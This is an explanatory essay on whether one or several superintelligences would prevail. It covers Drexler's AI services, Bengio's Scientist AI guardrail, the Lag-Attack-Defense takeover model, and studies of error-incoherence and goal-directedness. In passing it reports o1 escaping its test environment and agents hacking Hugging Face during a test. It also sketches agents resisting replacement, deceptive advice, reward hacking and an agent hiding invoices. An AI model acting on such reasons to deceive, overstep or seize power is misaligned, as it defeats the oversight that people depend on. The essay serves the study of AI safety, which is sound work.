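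Alternatively, the authority could give one agent the money and tell it to have a good 300-bed hospital open by 2030. The agent might do all the same work, perhaps with fewer misunderstandings because it wouldn't have to hand anything over.

| | A set of services | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Each service has a limited task, such as finding fire hazards. Only the board aims at a finished hospital. | The agent aims at a finished hospital from beginning to end. |
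| **Memory** | The authority keeps the project records and gives each service the part it needs. | The agent keeps its own record of the project and decides what to report. |
| **Authority** | The board chooses the plan and releases money stage by stage. | The agent chooses and spends, and the board intervenes if it notices a problem. |

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a regulator rejects the site because it may flood. The design service has finished its task and loses nothing, so the board asks it for another plan. The agent still has to open a hospital by 2030, which gives it a reason to fight the decision, perhaps by hiring a hydrologist who is more likely to approve the site. It also has a reason to talk the board out of replacing it, since that would delay the hospital by months. These are small-scale examples of Bostrom's instrumental goals. The design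 service has no reason to do either, though a well-trained agent might also refrain.

A service that only gives advice could still manipulate its client. Drexler's remedy lies in how developers score the advice. Suppose a plan would save the authority £10 million if the board adopted it. The board has a 50 percent chance of adopting the plan if the service describes it honestly, and 90 percent if the service leaves out the risks.

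expected savings = probability of adoption × savings if adopted

When a developer scores the service on expected savings, it gets a score of £5 million for honesty and £9 million for leaving out the risks, so training encourages deception. Scoring it only on the savings *if adopted* gives £10 million either way, so misleading the board does not raise its score. Drexler warns that competition could undo this benefit, since clients may prefer whichever service gives the most appealing advice.

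Services that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. If one service learns to get permits approved and another learns to avoid delays, together they may get a dangerous site approved, although neither has that aim. Drexler admits that connected services could start to behave like an agent that nobody intended, and that no sharp line separates agents from other systems. He leaves this problem, another case of group agency, to further research.

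### Power in the hands of the users

If Drexler is right, an AI that tried to seize control would be surrounded by other systems of similar ability. In his talk, he notes that taking over the world includes overthrowing the Chinese government, probably on the first attempt and without knowing its surveillance and AI capabilities. He expects an intelligent planner to advise against this. That is reassuring only if nobody has a large lead, and Bostrom's argument assumes that somebody will have one.

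Drexler thinks the greater danger comes from people. AI services can help criminals as readily as hospitals, and they can include strategic planning and battlefield command. He worries about propaganda, attacks on computer systems, and arms races that end in war. He expects leaders to keep the most important decisions for themselves. They may let AI control missile defences, which must respond within seconds, but a strategy unfolds slowly enough for a person to choose among the options an AI suggests. This would keep humans in charge, but it offers little protection against a leader who wants to use obedient AI for a coup.

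Services also don't guarantee a multipolar outcome. Drexler grants that accelerating progress could strongly centralise capabilities, for example in the company with the best development services.

### Whether the market will settle for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested a related idea in 2011. He distinguished a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to the user, from an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out. Google Maps suggests a route, for example, and the driver decides whether to take it.

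The independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents, partly because people are slow. If human approval takes up half the time of every trade, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the speed of trading. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

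Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think can learn more from the same effort. An agent that has learned when not to act can match a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool.

Much of Gwern's argument is compatible with Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Gwern counts it as an action when a program decides which part of an image to examine more closely, and a translation service could make thousands of such choices and still stop once the page is translated. The argument from speed is harder for Drexler to answer. If one authority lets an agent run a whole hospital project and opens its hospital a year early, its neighbours will want to do the same, even though Drexler is right that nobody needs to choose a hospital site in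 a millisecond.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could lead to an agent. An AI that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources may find that it is the most capable of those resources. The best plan for a hospital might therefore begin by putting the planning system in charge. A careful board could refuse, but a board that is behind schedule might accept.

Developers may not be able to choose freely between services and agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. This is weak evidence that o1 had a goal beyond the task, because it was still trying to complete the task, but it does show that an AI can pursue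 a bounded task by means its developers never meant to allow.

### Large models and open agencies

Shah, who reviewed *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects services to come first because they need less computing power. But he thinks a single integrated agent would outperform them at most tasks once developers could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task at once overtook systems that engineers had assembled from separate parts. An agent considering the entire hospital might notice that moving the pharmacy would both shorten the nurses' walks and reduce the fire risk, while two specialised services might each detect only one of these benefits. Drexler replies that developers can test separate parts more thoroughly and reuse them elsewhere. Shah agrees that services would still be useful, for example to test such an agent for signs of long-term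 planning.

A single language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. This settles part of the dispute against the 2019 report as many readers understood it, which was that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many uses.

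In 2023 Drexler restated his proposal to apply to language models, under the name "open agency". An open agency divides work into roles. Some models propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan with the critics' help, and task-focused agents carry it out within a budget and a schedule while other systems monitor the results. One large model could fill every AI role, so the proposal no longer depends on specialised systems performing better than general ones. The models receive the goal as a prompt, and most of their plans are discarded. The systems that carry out the chosen plan must be able to interpret it, which makes it harder to hide anything in it.

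This flexibility has a drawback, because copies of one model may share the same blind spots. If the model that proposes the hospital site misses the flood risk, a critic running on the same model may miss it too. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics, so the authority would probably need models from several developers. The idea has influenced at least one large research programme, Safeguarded AI, which the researcher known as davidad runs at the British research agency ARIA. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he still counts the programme as an open agency architecture.

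Drexler also conceded in 2023 that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, because a language model can play many characters on request, including one that wants to conquer the world. He wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably. This is less of a change than it may seem, since in 2019 he already thought that somebody would probably build a general agent unless others prevented it.

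### Guarding against agents that other people build

Drexler proposes countering these dangerous agents with a set of security services that have far more computing power, intelligence and equipment than any attacker. The services should exist before the agents do, and together they should make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve.

But defence may itself require an agent. A board that takes a week to compare five plans can't stop a hacking program that spreads in minutes. Drexler points to American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades but which allows an almost immediate counterstrike. People could likewise decide in advance what a defence system may do and let it respond at full speed. By Drexler's definition, that system would be an agent, though one with a narrow task. If one such system protected the whole world, whoever controlled it would have one of the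 defining powers of a singleton.

Several states could instead run separate defences. Each would have to believe that the others' systems were only for defence, which is difficult when the same skills can be used to attack. Drexler maintains that the world can be safe without a dominant AI, but he accepts that this may take more cooperation than people can easily achieve.

### Agents that work for hours

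By 2026, AI agents could do long pieces of work without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above that length.

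The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run, and a model still fails half of the tasks at that length. Even so, the figures count against Drexler's suggestion that general agents would be hard to build and add little value. Developers have built them and customers pay for them, so Gwern's prediction about market demand has held up well. A single agent often plans a job, carries it out and reports on the result, which combines roles that an open agency would keep separate.

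Other parts of the proposal have also held up. Most of these agents work on assigned tasks with limited permissions, and the user can stop them at any time. The underlying model usually stays fixed while the agent works, and the developer later trains a new version, much as with Drexler's self-driving cars. In these ways, today's agents look more like services than like Bostrom's AI that calculates pi forever. METR's figures can't show whether an agent's goals end with the task, because systems with and without a lasting goal could achieve the same score. An agent with a bounded task may also use methods that go beyond it. The OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test of their hacking skills (see "The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: one actor or many").

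### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further than Drexler. They want developers to build a highly capable AI that has no goals at all, which they call Scientist AI. It would explain the world and answer questions about it, but it would not act. One component, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, uses these theories to answer questions, and it gives each theory weight according to how probable it is:

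P(answer) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose the health authority asks whether the hospital's foundations will crack within twenty years. The system assigns a 70 percent probability to the site being solid clay, with a 2 percent risk of cracking, and a 30 percent probability to a stream running underneath, with a 40 percent risk. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 13 percent. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 2 percent, and the authority might build over a stream as a result.

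Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI could speed up research, including AI safety research. They also want to use it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate were too high. This could give an open agency a critic with no stake in the outcome.

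Keeping a system like Scientist AI free of agency may be harder than building it without agency. A user could ask which action would most probably get a hospital open by 2030, carry out the answer, describe what happened and ask again. A short program could automate this, and the combination would be an agent even if Scientist AI itself had no goals. If Scientist AI served as a guardrail on other agents, it would also have to be accurate when a capable agent was searching for harmful actions that the guardrail would miss. It would protect people only from agents whose operators had agreed to install it.

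## A model of whether one or several superintelligences survive

Drexler's argument that other AIs would obstruct a takeover holds only if those AIs can protect themselves in time. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present the Lag-Attack-Defense model of how far ahead an AI must be to disable its nearest rival before the rival has a defence.

### Four lengths of time

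The model has two AIs, a leader and a follower. The leader tries to disable the follower for good, and the follower tries to protect itself first. Four durations matter:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from an AI's creation until it pursues its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time (LT)** is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
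- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers an opponent with no defence, and it always fails against a completed defence. Deleting every copy of a rival's weights would count as an attack, and so would persuading a government to shut down the rival's data centres for good.

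If we count from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader attacks at TT + AT. The follower starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Subtracting TT from both sides leaves:

AT < LT + DT

The length of takeoff doesn't affect whether the follower's defence is ready in time, because takeoff takes equally long for both AIs. For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 days, and the follower starts 15 days after the leader. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the follower's defence is ready on day 118 and the leader attacks on day 130. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the defence is ready on day 28 and the attack comes on day 40. The follower has 12 days to spare in both cases.

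This no longer holds if one AI takes off more slowly than the other. If the follower's developers spend an extra 20 days making sure it shares human values, its defence will be ready 8 days too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that safety work might disadvantage an AI in this way, but they use a single takeoff time to keep the model simple.

Bostrom gives takeoff a larger role. He imagines that a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives its own improvement, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence three months before its nearest rival's AI began to drive its own improvement. This gap in capability makes no difference in the simple model, because a completed defence works however capable the attacker is. But a defence designed by a human-level AI seems unlikely to always stop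 a superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if success depended on relative capability.

### Putting in numbers

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each duration a probability distribution. In one of their cases, all three durations follow a normal distribution:

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
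| LT | 15 | 3 |
| AT | 30 | 3 |
| DT | 3 | 1 |

The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is greater than zero. The mean of this difference is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the durations vary independently, their variances add up, including the variance of the attack time:

standard deviation = √(3² + 1² + 3²) = √19 ≈ 4.36

The leader wins, making the outcome unipolar, only if the difference is at least 12 ÷ 4.36, or about 2.75, standard deviations above its mean. The probability of this is about 0.003.

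The paper's other case has a mean lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. The attack is also much faster than in the 3-in-1,000 case, but the longer lag alone would be enough. The table changes only the mean lag from the 3-in-1,000 case.

| Mean lag | Mean of LT + DT − AT | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −12 | 0.3% |
| 22 | −5 | 13% |
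| 27 | 0 | 50% |
| 32 | 5 | 87% |
| 60 | 33 | almost 100% |

Increasing the lag from 22 to 32 days turns a likely defeat for the leader into a likely victory. The probabilities are this extreme because the standard deviations are small. If the lag and the attack time each had a standard deviation of 10 days instead of 3, the chance in the top row would rise from 0.3 percent to about 20 percent. Real uncertainty about the durations therefore justifies much less confidence than either published case suggests.

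A rougher method needs only the order of the three durations. The leader wins if either the defence or the lag lasts longer than the attack, so the outcome is open only if the attack takes longest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days. That person might assign a total probability of 92 percent to the orders in which the leader must win, so a unipolar outcome would be at least that likely.

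Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally consider it quite likely that defence takes longer than attack, and that the lag is longer than the attack time. Their evidence on defence comes from cybersecurity, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1 percent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker wants to use. If the defender has fixed 99 of them, the attack will almost always fail. Heavy investment can therefore favour the defender, as Garfinkel and Dafoe found in a 2019 paper that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite. AI could make such investment much cheaper, but a follower benefits only if somebody fixes its flaws before the leader attacks.

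### When the AIs can choose

In the simple model, the leader knows that it is ahead, has only one rival, and attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then drop these assumptions. If the leader maximises expected utility and has a probability p of winning, it attacks only when:

p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(failed attack) > U(no attack)

Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving the follower alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If a failed attack would also end valuable trade with the follower, reducing its value to 0, the leader needs a chance above 60 percent. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than not attacking, it will attack however small its chance is. The follower will almost always defend itself, because defeat is so bad that even a small chance of preventing it is worth the effort.

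Letting the follower attack and the leader defend changes little. The follower's attack beats a defending leader only if LT + AT is less than DT, and the leader may strike first. Whether the AIs know who is ahead matters more. An AI that is sure the gap is six months, but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, has to worry that a rival is already preparing an attack, so it has more reason to defend itself and less reason to attack.

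More rivals also favour defence. A leader with a 90 percent chance of beating each of ten rivals has only about a 35 percent chance of beating them all, if the contests are independent. But if the rivals run similar software, a single flaw could disable all ten.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest how to replace attacks that always succeed or always fail with a probability. If the leader spends computing power C₁ on the conflict and the follower spends C₂, one possible formula is:

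P(leader wins) = C₁ᵐ ÷ (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

The exponent m determines how much an advantage counts. A leader with twice as much computing power wins 67 percent of the time if m is 1, and 97 percent of the time if m is 5. Nobody knows the right value of m for a conflict between superintelligences.

The model leads to several recommendations for people who want more than one AI to survive, though some of them could backfire.

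| Measure | Effect in the model | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fix software flaws before takeoff | Shortens DT | Expensive, although it also protects people from hostile AI |
| Limit the AIs' resources | Lengthens AT and probably DT, but not LT | Developers have to accept slower research |
| Start more AI projects | Shortens LT | Makes it harder to prevent or detect dangerous AI |
| Make AI designs more varied | Lengthens AT | Makes it harder to align every AI with one method |
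| Make failed attacks costly | Raises the chance of winning that a leader needs | Works only if others can punish the attacker |
| Give AIs limited or short-term goals | Makes victory less valuable | May make the AIs less useful for long projects |
| Keep AIs unsure of their rivals' abilities | Makes leaders less confident | May prevent peaceful agreements |

Limiting resources helps the follower survive by giving it time to catch up. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51, the leader wins by one day. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 days while the lag and the defence together take 126, so the follower survives.

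### Obedient tools and binding agreements

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reserve the term "AGI" for AI systems that are strategic and seek power. Such a system plans using a good model of the world, including what different kinds of power would allow it to do. They then ask how many of these systems will survive if at least one exists. Because their definition assumes that the systems seek power, their analysis provides no evidence that AI will have goals of its own. The reason to expect an attack is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument that power is useful for almost any goal. The analysis also treats each AI as a single actor, although a real attack might involve thousands of instances.

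If AI systems are obedient tools, the inequality can still apply to the people who control them. For two governments with a superintelligence each, LT would be the delay between their programmes, and AT would include the time ministers need to approve a plan. The utilities in the decision to attack would be the government's. A government may fear its rival, but it may also care about international law or the next election. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it chose not to attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, so its lead did not produce a unipolar outcome.

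The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which people control several superintelligences. It concludes that humanity could survive if a few governments controlled only a handful of them. If AI is obedient, each additional owner is another person or government that might start a catastrophic war. A large number of systems could therefore be dangerous, even though in the model a larger number makes a successful attack by the leader less likely.

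The model also assumes that the AIs cannot avoid conflict by making a deal. This may seem odd, because war destroys things that both sides want. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning 100 units of resources, but the war would destroy 20 of them, the leader can expect 72 units and the follower 8. Both would get more by splitting the 100 units 80 to 20 without fighting.

The political scientist James Fearon explained why rational opponents may fight anyway. They may have reason to misrepresent private information, such as their strength, or be unable to trust each other to keep a promise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would affect AIs. A leader could accept the follower's resources and then attack it, so the follower would gain nothing by handing them over.

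AIs might be able to solve the problem of trust by inspecting each other's code, as Bostrom suggested. They would also have to confirm that the inspected code was the code running and that nobody had hidden a different copy elsewhere. If they managed this, several AIs could survive even when AT was less than LT + DT. But an agreement that settled every important question and stopped newcomers from becoming powerful would come close to a singleton.

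Binding agreements would also change what governments should do about secrecy. An AI that can't make a deal is less likely to attack if it doesn't know how strong its rivals are, but if AIs can make deals, the same uncertainty makes it harder to find terms they all prefer to war.

### Whether many systems are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that the winner is aligned. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be aligned. These AIs could protect people directly or form a coalition that included humans, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

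With 20 AIs whose alignment is independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This is far better than 10 percent, but only if one aligned AI is enough to protect humanity from the other 19. On average, two of the 20 would be aligned, and the advantage over a single AI shrinks quickly if humanity needs more than two.

| Aligned AIs that humanity needs, out of 20 | Chance of having that many |
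|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

So 20 independent AIs are safer than one if four aligned AIs can protect humanity, but more dangerous if five are needed. Small states also usually have something to offer, such as a vote, a port or a mineral deposit, which makes the comparison with them less reassuring. People would be useful allies while they controlled power stations and chip factories, but perhaps not for long after they lost that control.

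The independence of the systems matters as much as their number. If all 20 are copies of one model and take their values from the same weights, there is a 10 percent chance that all are aligned and a 90 percent chance that none are. Copies can behave differently when they have different tasks (see "The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: one actor or many"), but 20 copies are still not 20 separate attempts at alignment. If four developers each run five copies of their own model, the chance that at least one model is aligned is 34 percent. That figure may be too high, because developers use similar data and training methods, and a method that fails for one will probably fail for others.

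Better alignment reverses the problem. If each AI has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI will probably be safe, but there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 independent AIs is misaligned. The other AIs may be able to contain it if defence is easy, but if attack is easy, a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that several AIs could fight for a long time without any winning. People might die in such a war even if none of the AIs meant to harm them. If the risk of a war that kills everyone were 2 percent a year, the chance of having at least one aligned AI and surviving for 50 years would be 0.88 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 32 percent. After about 108 years, that chance would fall below the 10 percent chance that a single AI is aligned. Over a long enough period, having many AIs is safer than having one only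 if they stop fighting.

### How far apart developers are now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

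These figures measure how often the leader changes, but not how far behind the others are. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, and Epoch AI reports gaps of four to 14 months.

If LT were four months, the follower would survive only if an attack took more than four months plus the time needed for a defence. Hacking into a rival's computers and deleting its model might take days, in which case four months is a very long lead. Building enough robots to occupy a country might take years, and then four months would hardly matter. Nobody has measured AT or DT for systems like these, so we can't tell from the lag alone whether the follower would survive.

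The published lags are also only a loose guide to LT. A model can stay on top for seven weeks with a lead of a single point, and can lose first place to another model from the same company. Developers may use a model internally for months before they release it, so the real order may differ from the public one. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for particular tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. If followers do this more than leaders, the true lag is longer than the index suggests. Above all, the index compares released models on a range of tests, while LT is the delay between two AIs that will each be able to disempower others.

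### Coalitions against the leader

Short lags between the leader and its rivals are one reason to expect several powers. To pull away, the leader must improve itself many times before they catch up. Training a new model often takes months. If each version takes the leader three months, it would complete only one before a rival four months behind began the same process. Progress may also get harder, because each further gain in AI has tended to require much more computing power than the last, and building data centres and power stations takes time even if an AI designs them.

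The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into control. Hacking could be fast, but winning elections or buying most of the world's computer chips would probably take longer than the lag. By then the rivals would be more capable too.

A leader might still win slowly, because an AI with more resources can use them to acquire more. But its rivals can join forces. If the leader has 40 percent of the world's computing power and two rivals have 30 percent each, the leader may be able to defeat either of them but not both together. European states formed coalitions against Napoleon for the same reason. AIs that understood the danger could form coalitions repeatedly, and a small group of powerful AIs might then last for a long time.

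The best reply from people who expect a single winner is that AI may improve too fast for coalitions to work. If every AI's capability doubles at the same regular interval, a leader's advantage over each follower is:

advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage with a four-month lag | Followers needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 2 |
| 2 months | 4 times | 4 |
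| 1 month | 16 times | 16 |
| 1 week | more than 100,000 times | more than 100,000 |

The table favors the followers by assuming that their capabilities simply add up and that they cooperate perfectly. Even so, a coalition of three or four companies could match the leader only if capability took at least about two months to double. Training may take months only because of how people build AI today. An AI that could learn new skills and improve its own software while running might double its capability much faster, though there is little evidence about how far such improvements could go.

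A coalition also has to form before the leader attacks. If the leader can disable each rival within ten days, it makes no difference that together they would have been strong enough to stop it a year later.

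## Experiments on whether models pursue stable goals

The Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes AIs that seek power and can complete long plans. Nobody can test a superintelligence for these traits yet, but researchers can give existing language models the same task many times and compare the failures. An AI with a stable unwanted goal should fail in much the same way each time, because it pursues the same goal in every attempt. If its failures vary between attempts, they look more like accidents.

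Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the amount by which single attempts scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is the model's error-incoherence:

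error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means that all the errors are consistent, and a score of 1 means that they are all inconsistent.

Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-no questions many times. Model A always gets the same three questions wrong and the other seven right. Model B has a 30 percent chance of error on every question. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, Model B averages 0.7 on each question. That is 0.3 short of the target of 1, so its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

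| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 30% |
| Bias squared, averaged over the questions | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.7 |

Asking Model B again will often correct a mistake, whereas Model A repeats its mistakes every time. This difference also affects how to count agents, because each attempt comes from a separate instance. A thousand copies of Model A would all make the same three mistakes, so they could amount to one actor, while the mistakes of a thousand copies of Model B would not form a consistent pattern.

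### Longer tasks, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they applied the formula to the probabilities the model gave each option. Two other versions of the calculation produced similar trends. For software repairs, they recorded which tests the repaired program passed, so two different repairs both counted as perfect if they passed every test.

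The clearest result is that the longer a model reasoned about a question, or the more actions it took on a software task, the more of its error came from variance. This was true of every model and kind of task tested. When Sonnet 4 was asked a safety question about being disconnected, for example, it gave a different answer almost every time.

The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than the smaller ones at every level of difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. A model can make fewer errors and still have a higher error-incoherence score. For example, if Model B's chance of error fell from 30 to 10 percent, its bias squared would be 0.01 and its variance 0.09, so its score would rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

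Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the models got larger, they quickly got better at aiming for the lowest point, but their consistency improved more slowly. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

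They also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. This is weaker evidence, because people may call anything with many aims incoherent. A surgeon who raises three children and runs a choir has more aims than a thermostat, but she may pursue all of them well.

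Averaging several attempts reduces variance. If we averaged seven attempts by Model B, its variance would fall from 0.21 to 0.03 and its score from 0.7 to 0.25, while its bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on the science questions. The method is of little use when an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as deleting a customer's database, because it can't go back and average several attempts.

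### Accidents or wrong goals

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that sets out to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. If advanced AI fails this way, copies of one model are unlikely to drift into a shared plan for taking over. Operators would then need the safeguards that other dangerous industries use, such as independent checks and reversible actions.

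The conclusion does not cover wrong goals that come from training itself. Suppose a company rewards a support assistant for closing complaints quickly. The assistant may learn to close them without solving anything, and further training will make it do so more reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect such errors to dominate if developers choose a poor objective and models become very capable. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. This exception is large because an AI that consistently pursues the wrong reward could still have the instrumental reasons to seek power that Bostrom describes.

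Critics mainly object that error-incoherence does not measure the coherence of goals. Suppose a purchasing agent secretly favours a particular supplier in one of every hundred runs. Its bias squared is 0.0001 and its variance is 0.0099, so it scores 0.99, which is almost perfectly incoherent. But in that one run it may invent a price comparison, place the order and hide the invoice, all to favour that supplier. The score compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether the steps within a run fit together. At the other extreme, a broken model that answers "yes" to everything scores 0, which is perfectly coherent.

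The researchers have accepted part of this criticism. They now use the narrower term "error-incoherence" and have revised the blog post to make clear that the score describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. They also reply that the measure would register consistent scheming against users as bias. That is correct if the AI schemes during the test, but an AI that behaved well until it had a real opportunity to scheme would show little error of either kind.

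Critics also said the paper exaggerated the effect of size. By their count, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions. The researchers dispute this reading, because the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In their revised post, they describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and emphasize length more. They still maintain that scale alone won't remove inconsistent errors, a more modest claim that fits the data better.

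Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To separate the two, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about equally accurate. This rules out the explanation that longer attempts are more incoherent only because they are at harder questions, but the question itself may still be responsible. In a physics problem, a short argument might lead to only one tempting wrong answer, while a long calculation could go wrong in many places. Attempts that happened to be long would then end in more varied errors, whichever model made them.

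Another experiment in the study also suggests that long reasoning may not cause error-incoherence. When the models' settings allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is having difficulty. The study covers models from the summer of 2025, so it is only indirect evidence about the agents of 2026, which can work for many hours.

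### Using all the skill a model has

Error-incoherence depends on whether a model fails consistently, but a model can also fail because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as follows:

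goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its skills allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. Separate tests of the model's skill at measuring blocks suggest that it could reach 19 centimetres, but it builds a tower of 17. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (19 − 15) = 0.5. A model with little skill would still score 1 if it did as well as that skill allowed, so the measure separates effort from ability more clearly than a count of successes does.

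Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. The models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. All of them took fewer measurements when the goal was to build a tower than when their only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their skill. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

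Two of the tests involve a setback, so they are a reasonable way to test whether models can adapt their methods. In one, the models had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the models could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, those that scored higher on goal-directedness were also more persistent. In the other test, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all their skill to build the towers they had planned.

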